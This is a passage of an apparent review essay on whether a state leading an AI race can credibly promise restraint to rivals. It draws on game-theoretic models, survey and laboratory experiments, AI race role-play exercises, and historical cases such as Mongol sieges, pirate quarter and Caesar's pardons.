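Patell and Guest use a three-step game between a leading state, A, and a rival, B, to study when such promises are believed.

1. Chance makes A either restrained or aggressive. A knows which it is, but B knows only the odds. A then sends a signal of size m. In the version called tying hands, this is a pledge that will cost A the amount m if A breaks it.
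2. B sees the signal and decides whether to launch a preventive attack. An attack ends the game and costs each side c.
3. If B has not attacked, A obtains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it against B.

An aggressive A gains V_D from dominating B, while a restrained A gains nothing. Being dominated costs B the amount V_B, which is more than the cost of an attack. The payoffs in the tying-hands version are:

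| Outcome | Restrained A | Aggressive A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks | −c | −c | −c |
| B waits and A exploits its advantage | −m | V_D − m | −V_B |
| B waits and A holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B could be reassured in two kinds of equilibrium. In a *separating* equilibrium, restrained and aggressive states send different signals, so B can tell which it faces. In a *pooling* equilibrium, both send the same signal, so B learns nothing about A's character, but it can still feel safe if the pledge would restrain even an aggressive A.

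Suppose an attack lowers each side's payoff by 10 and dominance is worth 50 to an aggressive A. If the penalty for breaking the pledge is 30, an aggressive A will make the pledge, wait until it has the advantage, and then break the pledge for a net gain of 20. If the penalty is 60, it will keep its word, because exploiting the advantage would leave it 10 worse off than holding back. A then makes the pledge whether or not it is aggressive, because B would attack if it refused. In general, an aggressive A keeps its word only if the penalty, m, is at least as large as the gain from dominance, V_D (m ≥ V_D).

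B cannot tell from this pledge which of the two kinds of state A is. If B trusted every state that made the pledge and attacked every state that did not, even an aggressive A would make it. A could then get at least 0 by keeping its word, but would get −10 if B attacked it.

### Why burning money proves nothing

A sunk cost signal is even less effective in this game. A now pays m at the start, whatever it does later, so the payment does not affect its choice once it has the advantage. The payment could help only by showing B that A is restrained, which would require a restrained A to be willing to pay more than an aggressive one. But a restrained A gains only by avoiding a war that would cost it 10, so it will pay at most 10. An aggressive A avoids the same war and also gets the chance to win 50, so it will pay up to 60 and can match any payment a restrained A would make.

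Spending on mobilisation can signal resolve, because a state that is ready to fight over a dispute may spend more than one that is bluffing. With promises of restraint, however, the state that most needs to be kept out has the most to gain from being trusted.

The result depends on war being equally bad for both kinds of state. Suppose a restrained A would lose 80 in a war and an aggressive A only 10. The restrained state would then give up as much as 80 to avoid an attack and the aggressive one still only 60, so a sunk cost of 70 would let B tell them apart. A restrained government that fears war more than an aggressive one does might therefore benefit from a sunk cost signal, but the signal would have to be very large, and B would have to know roughly how much each kind of government fears war.

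Patell and Guest get the same negative result for costs that A will bear later whatever it does, such as the upkeep of an installation. Costs that A recovers only if it keeps its promise, such as assets placed in escrow, work much like tied hands, and they too must be at least as large as V_D.

An amended version of the game does separate the two kinds of state. An aggressive A now also suffers a loss r if it leaves its advantage unused, because it fears that B will build its own powerful AI and wipe out the lead. The tying-hands pledge then separates the two types if V_D ≤ m − c and c ≤ r. With r at 20, the penalty at 65 and the other numbers as before, an aggressive A that pledges gets −15 if it breaks its word and −20 if it keeps it. It would rather refuse the pledge and be attacked, in which case it gets −10. A restrained A pledges and gets 0.

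B can now identify an aggressive A, but B then attacks, so the pledge brings peace only when A is restrained. The conditions are also demanding, because the penalty must be at least 60, compared with 50 in the pooling case, and the aggressive state must prefer a war now to a decisive advantage it cannot use. Patell and Guest show that the same change to the payoffs does not make sunk costs effective.

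### How much doubt a rival will tolerate

B may decide not to attack even if the penalty is smaller than the gain from dominance. If B believes A will exploit its advantage with probability p, it expects to lose p × V_B by waiting and c by attacking, so it waits if p ≤ c/V_B.

Patell and Guest derive this condition for the type shift problem, where p is the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive before it gets its advantage. The condition applies only if the state, once aggressive, would find the pledge worth breaking. If m ≥ V_D also held for the new leaders, the pledge would restrain them, and the change would not matter to B.

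Some illustrative numbers for the model's payoffs show how much doubts about whether the leader will gain a decisive advantage can reduce the reassurance a rival needs. Suppose B loses 10 if it launches a preventive attack and 100 if it is exploited. B holds back if it thinks the chance that the winner will be aggressive, p, is 10 per cent or less. If B also thinks the leader has only a 30 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage, its expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × p × 100, and it holds back as long as p is no more than about 33 per cent.

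The game assumes that an attack always succeeds. If an attack stopped the leader only half the time, B would tolerate up to a 20 per cent chance of aggression when it was sure the advantage was coming, and up to a 67 per cent chance when it thought the advantage was 30 per cent likely.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to expect a real rival to be slow to attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop an AI programme, and strikes on data centres in China or the United States would hit a nuclear-armed state over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again to stop a rival gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. In the arithmetic above, such evidence would raise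 B's estimate of the chance of a decisive advantage from 30 per cent towards 100. Just as reassurance became most urgent, the doubt B could tolerate about the leader's intentions would fall from 33 towards 10 per cent.

### Trust without a penalty

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more pessimistic about penalties and more hopeful about cooperation. For the sake of argument, they accept the two assumptions behind calls for an American race to superintelligence: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put survival first. They argue that, if so, a race could provoke a war, end in loss of control over the AI, or give whoever controlled it enough power to overturn democracy at home. They conclude that both sides should prefer mutual restraint to winning a race.

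They call this situation a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by doing what it expects its rival to do, so a promise to hold back only has to convince the rival. Such a promise would be worthless without enforcement in the better-known prisoner's dilemma, where each state would gain by racing whatever the other did.

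Katzke and Futerman doubt that a commitment could do more than that. A commitment changes a game by making betrayal unprofitable, and they think no realistic commitment between states could do this when survival is at stake. Patell and Guest's condition m ≥ V_D is much the same obstacle. Katzke and Futerman look instead to verification, which leaves the payoffs unchanged but lets each state see whether the other is complying.

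Verification is more useful to them because their states promise not to build superintelligence, and a rival that discovers a breach, for instance from the construction of huge data centres, still has time to respond. Patell and Guest's leader instead promises not to misuse an advantage it already has, and by the time B sees that promise broken, it is too late for B to respond.

With the payoffs above, a state in a trust dilemma should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11 per cent likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman argue that because a race is so much worse than mutual restraint, even very imperfect verification could be enough to justify holding back.

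The threshold also depends on how much worse it is for a state to hold back alone than to race alongside its rival. In their illustration the difference is a single point, yet they also say that a state at its adversary's mercy is in the worst position it can imagine. If that outcome were worth −100 and the other payoffs stayed the same, a state would need to be about 93 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. A mutual race might also be close to ruin. If a mutual race were worth −90, the threshold would fall to 56 per cent, which is still far above 11 per cent.

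One of their examples shows how suspicion can outweigh fear of the technology. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it abstains, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, and it regards either a Chinese victory or a Chinese loss of control as just as disastrous as losing control itself, so it builds. If a Chinese promise lowered that 20 per cent estimate to below 10 per cent, the United States would abstain.

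### A moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, treats the trust dilemma as one of several possible situations. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races develops AI faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses avoids the risk from its own AI but is more likely to lose to one that races. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If there is a catastrophe, both states get −C.

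W plays the same role as enmity in the 2013 model, but C can exceed 1, so a government can fear a catastrophe more than losing everything to a rival. The 2013 model excludes this possibility. Both states pause voluntarily if C is very high and race if it is low. At values in between, they may face a trust dilemma, or the leader may pause while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

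A leader's promise could matter most to such a laggard. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states paused, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and each state thinks a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good (C = 3). Under the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, with the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they plot, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard races, because it would pause only if C were at least 3.6. If it fully believed a promise worth 0.3 to the loser, that threshold would drop to 2.2 and it would pause too. It would also pause if it thought the promise only 41 per cent likely to be kept, because an expected 0.12 from losing is enough.

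A promise to share is less decisive between equals. If both states make and believe the same promise, a mutual pause becomes stable at C = 0.8 instead of 1.6, but a mutual race remains stable until C reaches about 5.9. Between 0.8 and 5.9, each state will pause only if it expects the other to pause, and it cannot infer that from a promise about how the winner will behave.

The model favors a moratorium by assuming that if both states pause, the risk of catastrophe disappears and one of them still wins the full prize. A pause that only postponed the danger would be worth less. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more damaging, citing experts' open letters, opinion polls, and the summits and safety institutes set up since 2023. Polls and letters are indirect evidence of how governments weigh the danger against losing a race. Rendall and colleagues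 report that the Trump administration still cites the risk of falling behind competitors as an argument against regulating AI.

### What the models leave out

None of these models covers both the race and the reasons for believing a promise. In the race and moratorium models, enmity and the winner's advantage are fixed numbers, so one can calculate the effect of a believed promise but not whether anyone would believe it. Patell and Guest explain why a rival would believe a promise, but the rival in their model can only attack or wait. It cannot speed up its own AI programme or cut its precautions, though a rival that fears exploitation too little to start a war may still fear it enough to speed up and cut precautions. Competing companies do not launch preventive attacks, so a promise between them would have to influence speed and precautions.

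Patell and Guest's game also ends with a government in full control of its AI and free to keep its word. Katzke and Futerman argue that one company, a project leader or part of the security establishment might hold the real power, and might not feel bound by the government's promise. If nobody controlled the AI, its developer's promise wouldn't protect anyone, even if it were sincere. A rival therefore has to judge the front-runner's competence as well as its intentions.

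All three games between states are played once, by two states that each act as a single person would. Roussel and colleagues note that a real race would involve repeated moves and perhaps more countries, and that politicians facing elections may not pursue their country's long-term interest. They add that a loser might go on to build its own AI, in which case the winner's reputation would still matter.

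The models also assume that the players know which game they are playing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. They see little sign of a race in China's public conduct, and note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips. But they warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. In a trust dilemma, a state that believes its rival is racing has reason to race as well, even if that belief is wrong.

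## Survey experiments, laboratory games and role-played crises

Experimenters can measure how far a rival trusts a promise, whereas in the game models the modeller chooses this. They can also test whether trust rises when the promiser has kept its word to someone else. By assigning good and bad records at random, they can make the promiser's record the only systematic difference between the groups they compare.

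### China's record with Vietnam

Cebul and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in March 2018 with a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Each respondent played a policy adviser in a crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. The Chinese leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if the United States refuses. Experts in the story explain that China would harass American forces in the East China Sea to push them out of the region.

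The experiment randomly varied two details. Respondents read that either China or the United States had military superiority in the region. They all read that China had settled a similar dispute with Vietnam in 2020 by agreeing to divide the Paracel Islands, but some read that China had kept to that deal for five years and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

Respondents then judged how likely China was to carry out its threat if the United States refused. They also judged how likely China was to challenge the American military presence even if the United States gave in, which measures belief in the assurance. Finally, they chose one of four responses, ranging from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs.

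| Difference between versions of the story | Belief in the assurance (five-point scale) | Belief in the threat (five-point scale) | Willingness to resist (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China kept its deal with Vietnam instead of pressing for more | +0.340 | −0.005 | −0.287 |
| China had military superiority instead of the United States | −0.181 | +0.397 | −0.184 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the −0.005. After adjusting for respondents' backgrounds and opinions, Cebul and colleagues estimate that a record of restraint made people about 13 per cent less willing to resist.

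This is an unusually direct test of whether a reputation carries over from one rival to another. Respondents had to infer how China would treat the United States from how it had treated Vietnam. The reputation models assume this inference, but historical cases rarely isolate it, because restrained states tend to differ from aggressive ones in other ways, such as their strength or how much they would lose from a war. The experiment also supports the view that an actor can be known for both resolve and restraint, since China's good conduct towards Vietnam did not make its threat less believable.

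The results on power fit less well with the explanation that Cebul and colleagues give for America's failures. Chinese superiority reduced belief in the assurance but raised belief in the threat by about twice as much, so respondents became less willing to resist. The median respondent thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, so extra power could still make the threat more convincing. Cebul and colleagues suggest that the effect on resistance could reverse in a crisis where the target already takes the threat for granted, but their experiment did not include one.

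They also found no clear sign that a good record helps a strong state more than a weak one. In their adjusted estimates, a good record raised belief in the assurance by 0.29 when the United States was superior and by 0.42 when China was, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On these estimates, though, a good record would more than offset the trust a strong state loses because of its power.

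The effects were small. On a scale from 0 to 4, average belief in the assurance was 1.72 among respondents who read that China had pressed Vietnam and 2.06 among those who read that it had kept the deal. Even the second group thought, on average, that further pressure was about as likely as not. China's record accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in answers. An effect of this size could persuade a rival that was already close to yielding, but not many others.

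Every respondent also read that China had either kept or broken a deal. Without a version in which China had no record, we can't tell whether good conduct earned trust or bad conduct lost it. A leader deciding whether to spare its first rival would want to know how much trust sparing it would earn compared with having no record.

Cebul and colleagues think that using a single past episode made their test harder, and a longer record might well have had a larger effect. But the episode closely resembled the new crisis, since both were island disputes in the same part of the world. The story also left no doubt about what China had done, whereas a real government would hear conflicting accounts.

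The respondents were also members of the public who had nothing at stake. Cebul and colleagues cite research finding that policy-making elites are more patient and better at anticipating an opponent's moves, so they expect officials to react in the same direction as the public. The results were similar among the respondents who most resembled policy-makers, but a test on officials would be stronger evidence. Officials whose country's survival was at stake might demand far more evidence than advisers in an imaginary dispute over islands.

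### What a broken promise costs

Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, points out that China's pressure on Vietnam was both a breach of an agreement and an aggressive act. Respondents might have distrusted China for its aggression even if it had promised nothing. A rival deciding whether to yield has reason to worry in either case. But if observers react only to the aggression, a leader who makes a promise first risks no extra penalty for breaking it, so the promise gives the leader no added reason to hold back.

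Takei kept the aggressive act the same and varied whether it broke a commitment. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Some also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. All the participants then said how likely they would be to believe that country's future commitments.

Mentioning China's earlier commitment lowered belief by 0.40 on a four-point scale and cut the share of respondents likely to believe China by 18 percentage points. For Japan, belief fell by only 0.16, and a 5-point fall in the share was not statistically significant. Takei expected this difference because people tend to blame a rival's bad behaviour on its character and an ally's on its circumstances. If observers also attribute a rival's good behaviour to its circumstances, as Mercer argued, a leader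 would find it much easier to lose a rival's trust than to earn it.

Takei also asked whether respondents supported the change of policy, would work with the government concerned, and trusted that government and its citizens. Only three of these eight comparisons (four questions for each country) showed a significant drop. Respondents did not become significantly less willing to work with either government. If rivals believe a leader less but deal with it as before, the leader has no reason to keep its word under the promise-keeping condition in the game models.

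Evidence is also mixed on the penalties at home that Kydd and McManus assumed in their model. According to Takei, Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that Americans disapproved of a president who entered a conflict after promising to stay out, and Quek found a similar reaction in 2017. But when Takei and Paolino repeated the 2015 study, they did not find the effect. Such penalties may therefore depend on the time and the issue, which makes them hard for a foreign government to rely on.

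Takei measured the damage after a promise was broken. He does not establish whether expecting that damage makes people more willing to believe a promise.

### Bargaining for money

In laboratory games, people lose money if they misjudge one another. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) used such a game to test Fearon's commitment problem. One player proposes how to divide a prize, and the other can accept or start a costly lottery for the whole prize. If the second player accepts, there is a known chance of another round, in which the proposer will be stronger.

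In this game, theory predicts more fighting when the players are more likely to meet again, although game theorists often expect repeated meetings to increase cooperation. Suppose each round's prize is worth 10, fighting costs each player 5, and the winner of a fight also takes all later prizes. The weakening player would win half the time now but only one time in ten from the next round on. If the chance of each further round is 0.2, the prizes are worth 12.5 in total, and fighting now is worth 0.5 × 12.5 − 5 = 1.25. The proposer can beat that by offering part of the first prize. If the chance is 0.8, the prizes are worth 50 and fighting now is worth 20. Accepting is worth at most 10, because in later rounds the weakening player could gain nothing by fighting and the proposer would have no reason to offer it anything, so the weakening player fights now.

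Tingley found that, broadly as predicted, bargaining broke down more often when further rounds were more likely, especially once players had experience of the game. *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems* (2017) describes two later laboratory experiments in which people also rejected offers when they expected their opponent to become more powerful.

These results show limits to what a leader can achieve by pointing to a long future together. A long future strengthens promises in the reputation models, but in Tingley's game the winner of one fight gets everything afterwards, so a longer future mainly increases how much a player can lose by being at the stronger player's mercy.

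People sometimes honour agreements that nobody can enforce, even when they would gain by breaking them. Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, put 198 students into pairs that stayed together for 30 rounds. In each round they competed for a prize of 100 francs, the experiment's currency. A coin flip could assign the prize to one of them, but either could reject the result. If either did, they fought a contest in which each spent money to improve their chance of winning. If both spent the theoretically best amount, 25 francs, each could expect a net gain of 25. A player who lost the flip and accepted the result got nothing, so in theory every loser should have rejected it.

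Most players who lost the coin flip accepted the result. Kimbrough and colleagues compared three versions of the flip. In one, every pair saw a flip for free. In the other two, both players had to agree to flip, which was free in one version and cost each player 5 francs in the other.

| | Compulsory, free | Voluntary, free | Voluntary, 5 francs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the pair used the flip | 100% | 71% | 26% |
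| Losers of the flip who accepted the result | 58% | 61% | 78% |
| Rounds settled without a contest | 54% | 41% | 20% |

A likely explanation is that the players were taking turns. A pair that always accepted a free flip would earn an average of 50 francs each per round, twice what they could expect from fighting. Everyone knew that the 30th round was the last, so by the strict backward reasoning of the last-period problem, this cooperation should never have started. Kimbrough and colleagues did see behaviour change near the end, and their figures leave out the first four rounds and the last one.

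However, the sacrifice was small. A franc was worth one cent, so a loser who accepted gave up an expected 25 cents, or less if they feared a bidding war. (People in such contests usually spend more than theory predicts.) The experiment also tested the loser's willingness to accept defeat. Once both players had agreed, the winner took the prize and could not exploit the loser further. A clemency promise has to address the danger of such exploitation.

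The 5-franc fee was a sunk cost, and pairs that paid it were more likely to honour the result. Kimbrough and colleagues suggest that paying encouraged each player to return the other's goodwill, and that players who planned to reject a loss were less likely to pay. But in Patell and Guest's model, sunk costs do not distinguish restrained states from aggressive ones. The results may differ because the laboratory pairs met again. A player who paid the fee, took their winnings and refused their losses would soon lose their partner's cooperation, whereas an aggressive state that gains a decisive advantage needs to be trusted only once. Even in the laboratory, the fee put off so many pairs that fewer rounds ended peacefully.

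### Role-played races to advanced AI

None of these experiments put people in the position of a government that expects a rival to dominate it permanently. *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise about AI, comes closer. Four teams usually play the United States, China and a technology company from each country. They negotiate, allocate research effort and take open or secret actions, and a facilitator decides the outcomes, partly by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which could change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

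*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the impressions of three facilitators who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from getting the AI technology they were racing for. In a typical case, China and Tencent launch a cyber operation to halt or steal the research of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Some attacks used conventional forces, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons.

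The facilitators think the trailing side often felt justified because no treaty would protect its autonomy if the leader won, so it saw the new AI as a threat to its existence. They say this often ruined games in which the leader had taken great care to make its AI safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that a good outcome often requires an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. The facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States, became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if such an agreement protected Western states.

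This conclusion is the facilitators' judgement and has not been tested by comparing otherwise similar games with and without such a guarantee. They do not say how many attacks occurred, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They also designed the exercise, decided the results of players' actions and helped write the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this let the facilitators steer the stories. The players were mostly young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans. In at least 25 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Such players may be quicker than real officials to see advanced AI as a threat to a state's survival, and their portrayal of China may reflect Western expectations more than Chinese policy.

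The exercise is more useful for showing how an agreement might break down. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one team with substantial AI resources usually defected. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until the safety research is complete, then continues in secret. But the rules may have encouraged defection. The facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply or try to cheat, and teams had little reason to protect their reputations because the game was about to end.

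Gruetzemacher and colleagues also ask what would stop a victorious China from reneging on a promise to let Western states build their own advanced AI. They answer that the safeguards would have to be built into the AI systems themselves, and rivals would have to be able to check that they were there. This would require unprecedented cooperation on each side's most sensitive security technology.

The two sides would also have to agree on what autonomy means. If China won, it might decide it had too much to lose by allowing independent Western systems and offer access to its own instead. Western governments would then keep their formal independence but might depend on AI that followed Chinese principles on censorship and surveillance. The same problem would arise in reverse if the United States won.

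## The historical record of sieges, conquests and piracy

People in a besieged city could die if they misjudged a promise of mercy, while players in a role-played crisis lose nothing real, so sieges are better evidence of how far people trust such promises when it matters. But cities were not randomly assigned merciful or cruel conquerors, and many of the surviving accounts come from people who had reason to exaggerate. Historians have to work out from scattered reports what a conqueror promised, whether he kept his word, how the next city heard about it and what that city then did.

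### Submission or destruction under the Mongols

In the thirteenth century the Mongols offered other peoples a choice between submission and destruction. According to Samuel White, a law lecturer writing in the Lieber Institute's *Laws of Yesterday's Wars Symposium*, the Mongol law code required them to declare war properly and to promise to spare a population that submitted voluntarily. In 1251 the ruler Möngke told his brother Hülegü to follow the same rule in Iran, to "treat with kindness and good will every man who submits" and to humiliate anyone who resisted. The Mongols called a city that refused a "bad city" and used their most brutal methods against it.

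Submission was burdensome because the Mongols could demand tribute, install their own officials and take men for the next campaign. They also claimed to rule the whole world, treated anyone who refused to submit as a rebel, and had a law against making peace with a people that had not submitted. A city therefore could not stay neutral unless the army never reached it.

White thinks the Mongols valued keeping one's word above every other custom of war. His evidence comes mostly from *The Secret History of the Mongols*, a life of Genghis Khan concerned with Mongol nobles, and only fragments of the Mongol law code survive. A rule that nobles enforced among themselves may have done little to protect foreigners. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the inhabitants of Merv, in Central Asia, agreed terms of surrender, but the Mongols then entered the town, drove everyone out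 and massacred them. White writes that the Mongols used captives as craftsmen, slaves and expendable labour in sieges, and executed them when they were no longer useful, which could explain such killings. Once a city had opened its gates, its people had no way to hold the Mongols to the terms.

Nishapur, a city in Khorasan in north-eastern Iran, broke its agreement with the Mongols before they destroyed it. It had submitted to two Mongol generals, who told it to reduce its walls and help any Mongols who passed by. According to the encyclopedia article *Mongol invasion of Khorasan*, the city ignored these orders and killed a commander, Toquchar, who tried to enforce them. The Mongols stormed it the following April and spared only 400 craftsmen. People in a city that later faced the Mongols might hear only that Nishapur had submitted and been destroyed, and could easily mistake the punishment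 for a Mongol betrayal.

The traditional death toll at Nishapur, 1,747,000, is hard to believe of a single city. It is about two and a half times the entire Mongol population at Genghis Khan's death in 1227, which *Deep Ditches and Well-built Walls* (Pow, 2012) puts at perhaps 700,000. By another account, each soldier at Urgench had to execute 24 people, so an army of only 20,000 would have killed 480,000. The Persian historian Juvaini, whose history includes *The Conquest of Bukhara*, is one of the main sources for these campaigns and was a high official in the Mongol government. History News Network argues that the Mongols' enemies exaggerated many of the atrocities and that the Mongols were happy to let them, because frightened people were more likely to surrender without a fight.

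Such stories could also work against the Mongols by making their promise of mercy harder to believe. During the invasion of Hungary in 1241, the churchman Roger of Torre Maggiore heard that the invaders had taken a German village and slaughtered everyone unfit for slavery. He describes people so panicked that they could not lift their weapons and stood staring into space. Such fear can end resistance without anyone accepting an offer. Other Hungarians had heard warnings of an invasion for so many years that they treated the news of the Mongols' arrival as a joke.

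When the Mongols left Hungary in 1242, Roger escaped from their column and stayed with other refugees on a defensible mountaintop for at least a month. Pow explains that the Mongols had so often pretended to retreat in battle that the Hungarians took the real withdrawal for another trick to lure them out.

Between 1236 and 1242, the Mongols absorbed every region they invaded on their western campaign except those in Europe (Pow does not count Russia as part of Europe). Historians disagree about why they turned back, and one common explanation is that they learned that their ruler, Ögödei, had died. Pow's main argument is that Europe's fortresses were too numerous and too strong for the men and siege engines the Mongols had. In their last weeks near the Adriatic, for instance, they attacked several fortresses without success. Pow finds that fortifications also caused them serious trouble in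 campaigns outside Europe. Korea's Goryeo dynasty was another exception to the rule that those who resisted faced annihilation.

In the first game model, strong walls can greatly increase the trust a rival needs before it yields. If walls raised the rival's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.45, the trust it needed would rise from 50 to 88 per cent, and at 0.5 it would have to trust the leader completely. A massacre like the one at Merv would therefore most reduce the Mongols' chances of persuading well-fortified cities to surrender. Weakly fortified cities might still surrender even if they thought their chances of being spared were poor.

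The claim that terror and mercy together produced surrenders is plausible, and the instructions to Hülegü show that Mongol rulers deliberately combined the two. Testing the claim would require knowing how many cities received an offer, how many accepted, and how the Mongols treated those that accepted and those that refused. Researchers have assembled comparable data on modern prisoners of war, but these accounts of Mongol campaigns contain only memorable cases.

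### Quarter from pirates

Pirates in the Atlantic and Caribbean made a similar offer in the early eighteenth century. They promised quarter, meaning mercy, to merchant crews that surrendered and death to those that fought. Leeson (2010), in *Pirational choice*, explains this as a way to limit their losses. Pirates often had at least three times as many men and guns as their victims, but a merchant crew could still kill some of them or damage their ship, and a battle might sink the cargo they had come for.

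The promise of mercy was easier to believe than the threat. Once the pirates held a ship, killing its crew gained them nothing, and sailors who expected to die might injure a few of their captors first. Pirates therefore had no reason to kill a crew that had surrendered. They had no immediate reason to kill one that had resisted either, so they needed a reputation for doing it, much as Selten's chain store needs a reputation for price wars. Leeson ranks the possible outcomes as follows, with 1 the best for each side:

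| Crew | Pirates | Crew's ranking | Pirates' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists | Spare it | 1 | 4 |
| Surrenders | Spare it | 2 | 1 |
| Resists | Kill it | 3 | 3 |
| Surrenders | Kill it | 4 | 2 |

The pirates do better by keeping their word whatever the crew does, so the crew, expecting them to keep it, surrenders. But the pirates' preferences in the game already include the effect on their reputation. Without that effect, pirates would prefer to spare even a crew that had fought, and crews would know that they could resist without punishment. The game shows how a reputation would work if pirates had one. The evidence on whether they did is in the court records, newspapers and captives' memoirs that Leeson uses.

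Word of how pirates treated crews spread through newspapers and released captives. The *Boston News-Letter* reported in 1718 that pirates butchered crews that resisted, and that sailors were now too frightened to fight. In 1723 it published the rules of Edward Low's company, which included "Good Quarters to be given when Craved". Pirates also released captives who could describe their treatment, and sometimes gave them goods the pirates had less use for. In 1721 the British government made it an offence for armed merchant crews not to resist, which suggests that most were not fighting. Leeson says the law did not work.

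A crew also had to know whether its attacker was a pirate. Spanish coast guard ships seized British merchant ships too, often far from the coasts they were supposed to guard, but they were less free to kill a crew that had resisted. When an unknown ship approached Captain William Wyer's in 1718, his men told him they would fight to the death against Spaniards but would not fight pirates. Leeson argues that crews could identify pirates by the black flag, the Jolly Roger. Flying it added little to the risk pirates faced, because a court would hang them with or without it, but a coast guard crew that flew it risked losing the legal protection of its government commission and being hanged for piracy.

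The black flag was an imperfect signal. Some coast guards also flew it where capture was unlikely. One hoisted it against ships it could overpower and produced a commission from the governor of Puerto Rico when it met stronger ones. One pirate crew of five said that making a black flag would be as good as having fifty more men. Pirate crews also added their own designs, such as skeletons, hourglasses and bleeding hearts, which protected a strong crew's reputation when a weak crew had to run away.

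The leader in Patell and Guest's game uses pledges to try to prove that it will hold back, whereas the pirates' flag proved that they were free to kill. One witness took it to mean that the pirates would "neither give nor take Quarter". A crew that read the flag this way had no promise to trust, and Wyer's men behaved as though they had none. When the approaching ship turned out to be Blackbeard's, they left their own ship because they believed his crew would murder them. Leeson cites the episode as evidence that the pirates' policy worked. It is good evidence that sailors feared the threat, but it counts against the idea that they trusted the promise to spare them.

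Keeping the promise required some discipline among the pirates. Several captives reported a rule against harming prisoners after giving quarter. Such a rule makes sense because one violent sailor who lost his temper could damage everyone's reputation. William Snelgrave, a captain whose account Leeson often uses, was attacked after his captors had promised him quarter. The pirate commander apologised and called it the fortune of war. He then promised to treat Snelgrave kindly if he answered questions truthfully and his crew made no complaints against him, but said the pirates would cut him to pieces if he lied.

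Quarter thus came with further conditions. Pirates could see whether a ship fired at them, but could less easily tell whether a captive had hidden his money or thrown it into the sea. Leeson argues that they punished such breaches with extreme cruelty to deter other captives. Pirates might recover hidden money through torture, but if the money had been destroyed, torture gained them only a more frightening reputation. After one captain dropped a bag of 11,000 gold coins into the sea, Low mutilated him and killed all 32 men aboard. The report mentions no offence by the others, so sailors who surrendered could be killed for what their captain did afterwards.

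Leeson calls his account "unavoidably conjectural", since few pirates could write and fewer explained their reasons. *Capitalists of the Caribbean*, a review in Commonplace of his book on the subject, suggests that he may lean too heavily on economic self-interest. The pirate Bartholomew Roberts is a difficult case for the account because he claimed to want a merry life and a short one. Leeson treats such talk as a useful show of recklessness. If Roberts meant it, he gave little weight to later contests (a low δ in the promise-keeping condition). He could still have kept his promises to crews that surrendered, because breaking them would have gained him almost nothing. It would be harder to explain by self-interest why he took the trouble to punish resisters, and anger might explain it better.

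The historian David Cordingly, whom Leeson quotes, says that most merchant ships surrendered to pirates without a fight. It is unclear how many did so because they believed the promise. Merchant crews had other reasons to surrender, since they were usually outnumbered and the cargo mostly belonged to someone else. The record is also incomplete because pirates sometimes sank captured ships to stop anyone from reporting them, and crews killed after surrendering could not report that the promise had been broken.

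### Caesar's pardons

Julius Caesar's conduct in the Roman civil war is better evidence of trust, because he spared opponents who had fought him. When the Italian town of Corfinium surrendered to him early in the war, in 49 BC, he released the leading men he captured there. In a letter to Oppius and Balbus, his agents in Rome, he called this policy a new way of conquering, "to strengthen one's position by kindness and generosity" (translated in Canfora, 2013). He wrote that others had made themselves hated by their cruelty and soon lost what they had won, except for the dictator Sulla, whom he did not intend to imitate.

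Caesar's agent Balbus sent a copy of the letter to the senator Cicero, who sent it to his friend Atticus, so the promise reached people still choosing sides. According to Suetonius, in *The Life of Julius Caesar*, Pompey threatened to treat anyone who did not take up arms for the government as an enemy, while Caesar said he would count neutrals as friends. Caesar even let centurions he had appointed on Pompey's recommendation go over to Pompey. Later, during surrender talks at Ilerda in Spain, Pompey's commanders killed those of Caesar's soldiers they found in their camp. Suetonius presents Caesar's response as an example of his restraint.

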